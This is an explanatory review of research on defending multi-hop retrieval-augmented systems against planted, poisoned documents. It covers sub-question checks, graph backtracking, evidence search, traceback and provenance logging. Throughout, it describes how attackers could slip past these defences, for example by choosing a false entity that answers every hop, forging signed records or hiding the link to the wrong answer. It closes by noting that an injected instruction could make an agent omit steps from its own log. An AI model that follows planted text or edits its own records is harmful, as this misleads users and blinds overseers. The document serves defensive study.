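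## Checking a sub-answer before the next step uses it

A program that accepts only the names of towns will accept "Kelby". To reject a planted answer like this, the system has to compare the sub-answer with evidence before the next search uses it. The check has to find a conflict or a better source. Confirming that a retrieved document supports the sub-answer isn't enough, because the planted page supports "Kelby".

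### Checking against the sub-question

Even a simple check for support fails if it uses the wrong question. Many systems score each retrieved passage against the user's question and discard those that score badly. *Verification Without Sufficiency*, from August 2026, tests this with an entailment model, a small language model trained to judge whether one text implies another. A program turns the question into a statement that leaves out the answer, so "Who directed Inception?" becomes "a person directed Inception". The model then estimates the probability that a passage implies the statement.

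The results are given as AUC, the probability that a passage needed for the answer scores higher than an irrelevant one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On SQuAD, a set of single-hop questions, the AUC was 0.927, or 0.951 when the statement included the correct answer. On multi-hop questions, it was only 0.643 for HotpotQA, 0.560 for MuSiQue and 0.523 for 2WikiMultihopQA, and including the correct answer raised none of these above 0.67.

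The method fails because, as with RobustRAG on an unsplit question, no single passage covers the whole chain. On HotpotQA, the model gave a needed passage an average probability of 10% when it read that passage alone and 56% when it read both needed passages together. When the second passage was irrelevant, the average was only 13%, so the increase did not come from the extra length.

Filtering passages this way was worse than not filtering. When Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote the answers, the filter reduced exact match from 47% to 34% on HotpotQA, from 34% to 28% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 21% to 10% on MuSiQue's two-hop questions. It let through fewer than half of the needed passages.

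Scoring against the sub-question works much better. In a test on 500 MuSiQue questions, the same entailment model had to identify the paragraph that supports a later hop:

| Statement built from | AUC |
|---|---|
| The original question | 0.546 |
| A sub-question that Qwen2.5-7B wrote from the question alone | 0.533 |
| A sub-question that Qwen2.5-7B wrote after reading the top retrieved paragraph | 0.637 |
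| MuSiQue's own sub-question | 0.840 |
| MuSiQue's own sub-question with its correct answer | 0.936 |

A system that already splits questions could make this change with almost no extra work, by passing the checker the sub-question instead of the original question. But the 0.840 is a best case, because MuSiQue's sub-questions are well written and have the earlier answers filled in. Sub-questions written by Qwen2.5-7B gave less than a third of that improvement, and they helped only on two-hop questions where the top retrieved paragraph was relevant.

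A good AUC also doesn't guarantee better answers. Scoring pairs of passages on HotpotQA gave an AUC of 0.811, but the top-scoring pair was correct only 44% of the time, and filtering did not improve the answers. The paper does not test the sub-question check in a complete system.

It also does not test the check against an attacker. For the sub-question about the museum's location, the statement would be "the Tarnfell Museum stands in a town". The planted page implies this as fully as the museum's own page does, so both would pass. If the system then accepted "Kelby", the genuine page about the Sarn would pass the next check too. The check might still reject a KidnapRAG bait page that never names a town, but an attacker could easily add a town's name.

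### Trained checkers and self-checks

In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge whether each step of a search is logical and whether the retrieved documents support it. The training labels came from a larger model, QwQ-32B, which marked every step in 31,728 search runs as correct or incorrect and gave a reason.

The checker then helped choose training examples for a search model, which runs without the checker once trained. The model averaged 34.5% exact match over five test sets, compared with 32.7% when the examples were chosen using final answers alone. The improvement was 2.7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA but only 0.2 on MuSiQue.

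Kim and colleagues also looked at runs in which the first search missed the needed passage and a later one found it. On 2WikiMultihopQA, their model answered 52.8% of these questions correctly, compared with 47.4% for Search-R1, a model trained only on final answers. On MuSiQue, the two models did equally well. The comparison is imperfect because the two models' first searches failed on different questions.

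Evidence was missing in these runs rather than false, and Kim and colleagues did not test an attacker. Finding nothing gives a model a reason to search again, but finding the planted page does not. A step that takes "Kelby" from that page is logical and supported by a document, so the checker would probably label it correct. *SAFE* (2026) also trains a checker for individual steps, but its verified test set excludes questions with contradictory evidence, which a planted page usually creates.

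Having the answering model check its own work would take fewer resources. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Telling them to criticise their reasoning, or to verify each step before going on, made the reasoning worse in 78% of the conditions, as scored by other language models. The average effect was small, and larger models may do better.

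But even a stronger model would reread the same planted page. Rereading the same page is also why voting over three runs did little against the Salience Induction attack.

### Looking for dead ends and rival answers

Another approach is to check the chain for signs that something is wrong. *Defense Against Knowledge Poisoning Attack on GraphRAG* (Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha, 2026) introduced HoG-GRAG, a defense for systems that store their corpus as a graph of entities and relations. It assumes that each hop in an unpoisoned chain has exactly one answer.

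1. The system retrieves the part of the graph that best matches the user's question and takes the sub-questions in order.
2. For each sub-question, GPT-5-mini lists every answer that the retrieved part supports, without choosing between them.
3. If a hop has no answer or several, the system flags the question and begins a repair from the first hop.
4. During the repair, if a hop has several answers, the system uses the first on the list and saves the others. If a hop has none, it looks for an answer in the full graph.
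5. If the full graph has no answer either, the system backtracks to the latest saved alternative and discards everything it had added since. With no alternative left, it goes back one hop and answers that hop again from the full graph.
6. Once every hop has an answer, the system prunes the graph to the relations behind those answers, and the main model answers from what remains.

If several answers remain at the last hop, no later hop can rule any of them out, so the system picks the one whose evidence overlaps most with the evidence for earlier hops.

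Suppose the retrieved part of the graph places the Tarnfell Museum in both Kelby and Ostrey. The first hop has two answers, so the system flags the question. During the repair it tries Kelby, the first on the list, and saves Ostrey for later. If the graph contained no river through Kelby, the second hop would fail. The system would then return to Ostrey, drop the false relation, find the Leve and answer "Ada Morrow".

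But Kelby does lie on a river. Even if the retrieved part leaves out the Sarn, the system will find it in the full graph and continue to Joss Pell. It never reaches a dead end, so it never returns to Ostrey. The last step then prunes the true relation because the chain didn't use it, and the system gives the wrong answer even though it correctly detected a problem. The answer would have been right if Ostrey had been first on the list.

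If the retrieved part contains Kelby, the Sarn and Pell but not Ostrey, every hop has exactly one answer. The chain is then consistent, and the system flags nothing.

Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues report an example of this. The question was which stadium hosted the bowl game in which Jeff Tisdel coached Nevada to victory. The correct chain leads through the 1996 Las Vegas Bowl to Sam Boyd Stadium. After the attack, the first hop returned the Rose Bowl, and the second returned Liberty Bowl Memorial Stadium. The second answer was a stadium, as the question required, and was the only candidate, so nothing looked wrong. In another example, the attack changed only the last hop, so no later hop could contradict the single false answer the graph returned.

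### How well HoG-GRAG works

The tests used Microsoft's GraphRAG and a similar system, LightRAG, both running on GPT-4o-mini. The attack resembled GRAGPoison, which replaces one relation in the graph with a false one. For each system and test set, Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues collected 300 questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. They measured false alarms on another 300 questions with no planted text.

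| System and test set | Attacks flagged | Correct after repair, of those flagged | Correct after repair, of all attacked | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRAG, MuSiQue | 82.7% | 72.6% | 60.0% | 7.7% |
| GraphRAG, HotpotQA | 79.7% | 84.5% | 67.3% | 6.3% |
| LightRAG, MuSiQue | 77.3% | 69.8% | 54.0% | 9.3% |
| LightRAG, HotpotQA | 70.7% | 61.3% | 43.3% | 8.0% |

The paper gives recovery rates of 61.3% to 84.5% for "poisoned questions". These appear to be percentages of the flagged questions rather than all 300, because they correspond to whole numbers of questions only on that basis. The fourth column uses this reading to calculate that the defence restored the right answer to between 43% and 67% of all attacked questions. That is still a large improvement, since the system got all of them wrong without the defence.

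A false alarm does little damage. The system still answered 97.7% to 99% of the unattacked questions correctly, and the defence needed an average of three to four calls to GPT-5-mini per question. The flags would be much less useful as a warning to staff. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, a detector that caught 80% of attacks and wrongly flagged 8% of unattacked questions would raise about 100 false alarms for every attack it caught.

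Between 71% and 84% of the flagged attacks had a hop with no answer. HoG-GRAG is therefore best at catching false entities that leave a later hop unanswered. An adaptive attacker could choose a false entity that gives every later hop an answer, such as a town with a river and a bridge. A page that spells out the whole false chain, as in AuthChain, might also supply an answer at every hop. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the defence.

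All the questions had two hops. A longer chain has more steps at which a false entity could fail to lead to an answer, but also more ways for the repair to go wrong, so the effect on the rates is hard to guess.

The tests also relied on ready-made sub-questions being correct. MuSiQue supplies its own, and the ones for HotpotQA came from a separate dataset called BREAK. A system that writes its own sub-questions will make mistakes, and a badly worded one could have no answer in the graph even without an attack, which would raise the false alarm rate. A town that really lies on two rivers would also cause a false alarm.

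### Searching for evidence that separates the answers

When HoG-GRAG finds two towns, it tries one and checks how far it can continue. A system could instead look for a source that settles which town is right. *Socrates-RAG* (Zhao, Zou and Liu, 2026) describes a system designed to do this. The model lists the rival answers and writes a search query for an unresolved fact that would separate them. After reading the results, it can write one more query. It then gives an answer with citations or replies that it cannot determine one.

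For the museum, the competing answers would be Ostrey and Kelby. Another search for "Tarnfell Museum location" might only return more copies of the planted claim. It might be better to search for which town council licensed the museum, since a council's own register would support only one of the towns.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on 48 invented cases about people, archives and vaults, so that the model could not know any answer from training. Each case began with several documents, including two planted pages that made the same false claim. The searchable collection contained a signed official record with the truth and three more planted pages. In half of the cases, this record answered the question. In the others, it only named an archive and a storage rule, which the model had to use in a second search to find the final record.

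The comparison system used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and could also run two searches with three results each. It wrote ordinary search queries meant to find relevant text, a method called query expansion.

| System | One-hop cases correct | Two-hop cases correct | All correct | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates-RAG | 24 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 45 of 48 | 0 |
| Query expansion | 24 of 24 | 14 of 24 | 38 of 48 | 1 |

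The whole gain came from the two-hop cases. In seven of the eight cases that only Socrates-RAG solved, its first search found the signed record, and its second search used the name it had just found. Query expansion kept searching with broad terms and found more planted pages. The systems differed on only nine cases, so the result is barely significant (p = 0.039).

Socrates-RAG generated 1.8 times as much text as query expansion and took 1.6 times as long. It had little or no advantage in two smaller trials of 12 cases each. When the first documents contained the exact reference numbers of the official records, Socrates-RAG solved all 12 cases and query expansion solved 11. When the documents named only the type of source to look for, both solved 11. A capable model can often work out where to look without special instructions.

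### Why RobustRAG gave 48 wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues also tested two defences that do not search again on the initial documents. RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately and counts keywords, gave a wrong answer in all 48 cases. TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and compares the rest with the model's own knowledge, gave 24 wrong answers and declined to answer the other 24.

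They don't count this as a fair defeat for either, because no way of combining the passages could have produced the true answer. None of the initial documents contained the evidence needed, and the model's own knowledge couldn't help because the facts were invented.

The two methods could work together. A search for "town council museum register" might return several genuine pages about Ostrey, and RobustRAG could then stop a single planted page from outweighing them.

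### What the search has to find

Both active systems in the *Socrates-RAG* test declined to answer unless the cited pages included either a signed record that linked the subject directly to the answer, or a signed record together with the second one it pointed to. This rule helps explain why the two systems gave only one wrong answer between them.

The rule checks only the text of the pages, so a planted page that looks like a signed record could fool it. The planted pages in the test were not written to look like signed records, but a real attacker might try this, since citing respected institutions made AuthChain's planted pages much more persuasive. A safer rule would check where a page comes from, for example by accepting a council register only from the council's own website.

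The method also needs conflicting evidence. If the first search returned only pages that place the museum in Kelby, the model would have no competing answers to compare. An operator could require a second source for every sub-answer, but one may not exist for an obscure museum. The user would then often get no answer.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. The cases all followed one template, the search matched words rather than meanings, and the attacker did not adapt to the defence. Their proof that the method works covers only cases where the right evidence exists and two well-chosen searches will find it.

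### Tracing a wrong answer to its document

If a false sub-answer gets past every check, the operator may hear about it only when a user complains. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced RAGForensics to find the documents responsible. It starts with the user's question and the wrong answer:

1. The system retrieves the five texts that best match the question.
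2. A language model reads each text and judges whether it pushes towards the reported answer, regardless of whether the answer is true.
3. The system marks the texts that do as poisoned and leaves them out of the next search.
4. It repeats these steps until it has found at least five texts that the model judges harmless.

The operator can then remove the marked texts and ask the question again. If the answer does not change, the error probably came from the model and not from an attack.

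With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly, depending on the attack and the test set. It missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned texts and wrongly marked at most 2.7% of the harmless ones as poisoned. When attackers knew the method and tried to disguise their texts, it missed at most 4.7%. The method works only when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, so it would fail if the planted texts caused a different wrong answer each time.

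A later paper by some of the same researchers is less positive. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, report that RAGForensics fails when attackers deliberately hide the connection between a text and the wrong answer. Their own method, RAGOrigin, combines three measurements for each text $u$:

$$RS(u) = \frac{ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)}{3}.$$

$ES$ is the retriever's similarity score between the text and the user's question. $SC$ is how well a language model can predict the question given the text, and $GC$ is how well it can predict the wrong answer. The method puts all three on a common scale, averages them, splits the texts into two groups by score, and marks the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

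### Why a chain misleads the traceback

Both methods look for texts that connect the user's question to the wrong final answer, but in a chain of sub-questions there is often no such text. Suppose a user reports that "Joss Pell" is the wrong answer to the Tarnfell question. RAGForensics retrieves texts for the whole question and uses a model to check whether each one leads to the answer "Joss Pell". The planted page places the museum in Kelby and never mentions Pell, so the model would classify it as harmless. If the search also returned the genuine page about Pell's bridge over the Sarn, the model would mark that page as poisoned, and the operator would delete it while the planted page remained.

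RAGOrigin would have a similar problem. The planted page would score high for its connection to the question but low for its connection to "Joss Pell", and the genuine page about Pell would do the opposite, so either could end up in the higher-scoring group.

These are predictions from the design, since neither method has a published test on a system that splits questions. The HotpotQA results don't confirm or refute them, because those tests used a single search for the whole question and each planted text promoted the final answer directly.

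One remedy is to trace one hop at a time, but the operator has to find the first false sub-answer before tracing it. Given the sub-question "In which town does the Tarnfell Museum stand?" and the answer "Kelby", RAGForensics should find the planted page easily. If the operator ran it on all three hops, it would also mark the genuine pages about the Sarn and Pell, because each supports the sub-answer at its own hop.

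### Finding the hop that went wrong

Checking sub-answers is hard to automate. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) put a known fault into one hop of a search agent's run, let the agent continue, and then tested whether different methods could identify the faulty hop. All the methods had access to the correct final answer, which an operator may not have.

The faults most like poisoning changed one fact in an otherwise relevant document. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 and answered questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Among the runs that ended in a wrong answer, the methods named the right hop this often:

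| Method | Fault at hop 1 | Fault at hop 2 | Fault at hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the whole run | 43% | 49% | 57% |
| Repair one hop and keep the later ones | 88% | 59% | not tested |
| Repair one hop and rerun the later ones | 92% | 14% | not tested |

Both repair methods begin with the first hop and stop as soon as a repair gives the right final answer. This explains the 14%, because rerunning everything after hop 1 also replaces a faulty hop 2, and the later fault is then wrongly attributed to hop 1. Testing the hops from last to first might avoid some of these mistakes.

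Results were worse in three-hop questions with Claude Haiku 4.5 when the faults were cruder, such as empty search results, irrelevant documents or outdated claims. When the fault was at hop 2 or 3, the language model and the method that keeps later hops identified the faulty hop in only 25% to 48% of failed runs.

The repair methods also had an advantage a real operator would lack, because the researchers changed only the agent's copy of a document, so repeating the search returned a clean version. In a poisoned corpus, the same search would return the planted page again, so an operator would have to repeat the hop several times, leaving out a different document each time.

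Most of the changed facts did not prevent a correct final answer. The agents still answered correctly in 71% of runs with a change at hop 1, 70% at hop 2 and 27% at hop 3. The clean corpus probably helped here too, since a later search could find the original fact. The false fact appeared in a later query in only 6% of the runs where the agent searched again.

That 6% is a poor estimate for bridge entities. About two thirds of the changes were to the final answer, which a later query has no reason to mention, and only a fifth were to a bridge entity. Some replacements were also implausible. In one run, "East Timor" became "Chris Harrison", and the agent then had to find the president of a person. A more plausible replacement, such as "Kelby" for "Ostrey", would be much harder to notice.

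### What a record has to contain

An operator can investigate a single hop only if the system has kept a record of it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on this subject, describes such a provenance record as a graph. The graph contains the documents, queries and answers from a run, the steps that used or produced them, and the relations between them.

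Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a claim from anything that merely influenced it, and a chain needs a record of both. The page about Pell's bridge supports the final answer, while the planted page only led the system to search for that bridge. A list of citations for the final answer would include only the genuine page, so an investigator has to find the planted one by tracing the influence back from "Joss Pell" to the query about the Sarn, then to "Kelby", and then to the page.

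A poisoned sub-answer is much easier to trace to its source when each hop has its own context. If the first hop's prompt contained five passages, the investigator has only those five to examine. In a shared context, every passage retrieved so far could have influenced each later step, so by the third hop the investigator has to consider all of them. The model's citations can narrow the list, but a model may not cite everything that influenced it.

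The record should also include the text of each passage as the model read it. An attacker who edits a web page can change it back after the attack, and a stored address would then lead to a harmless page. If the attacker altered one sentence of a useful article, the exact text lets the operator remove that sentence and keep the rest. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) traces poisoning to individual characters because a score for the whole document can miss a short planted phrase.

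Few systems keep records this complete. Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests a provenance record end to end, and few reports of records that would reveal tampering. Tampering is the smaller concern when attackers can only plant documents, because they cannot reach the operator's logs. It matters more if the agent can write to its own record, since an injected instruction could then cause the agent to leave something out.
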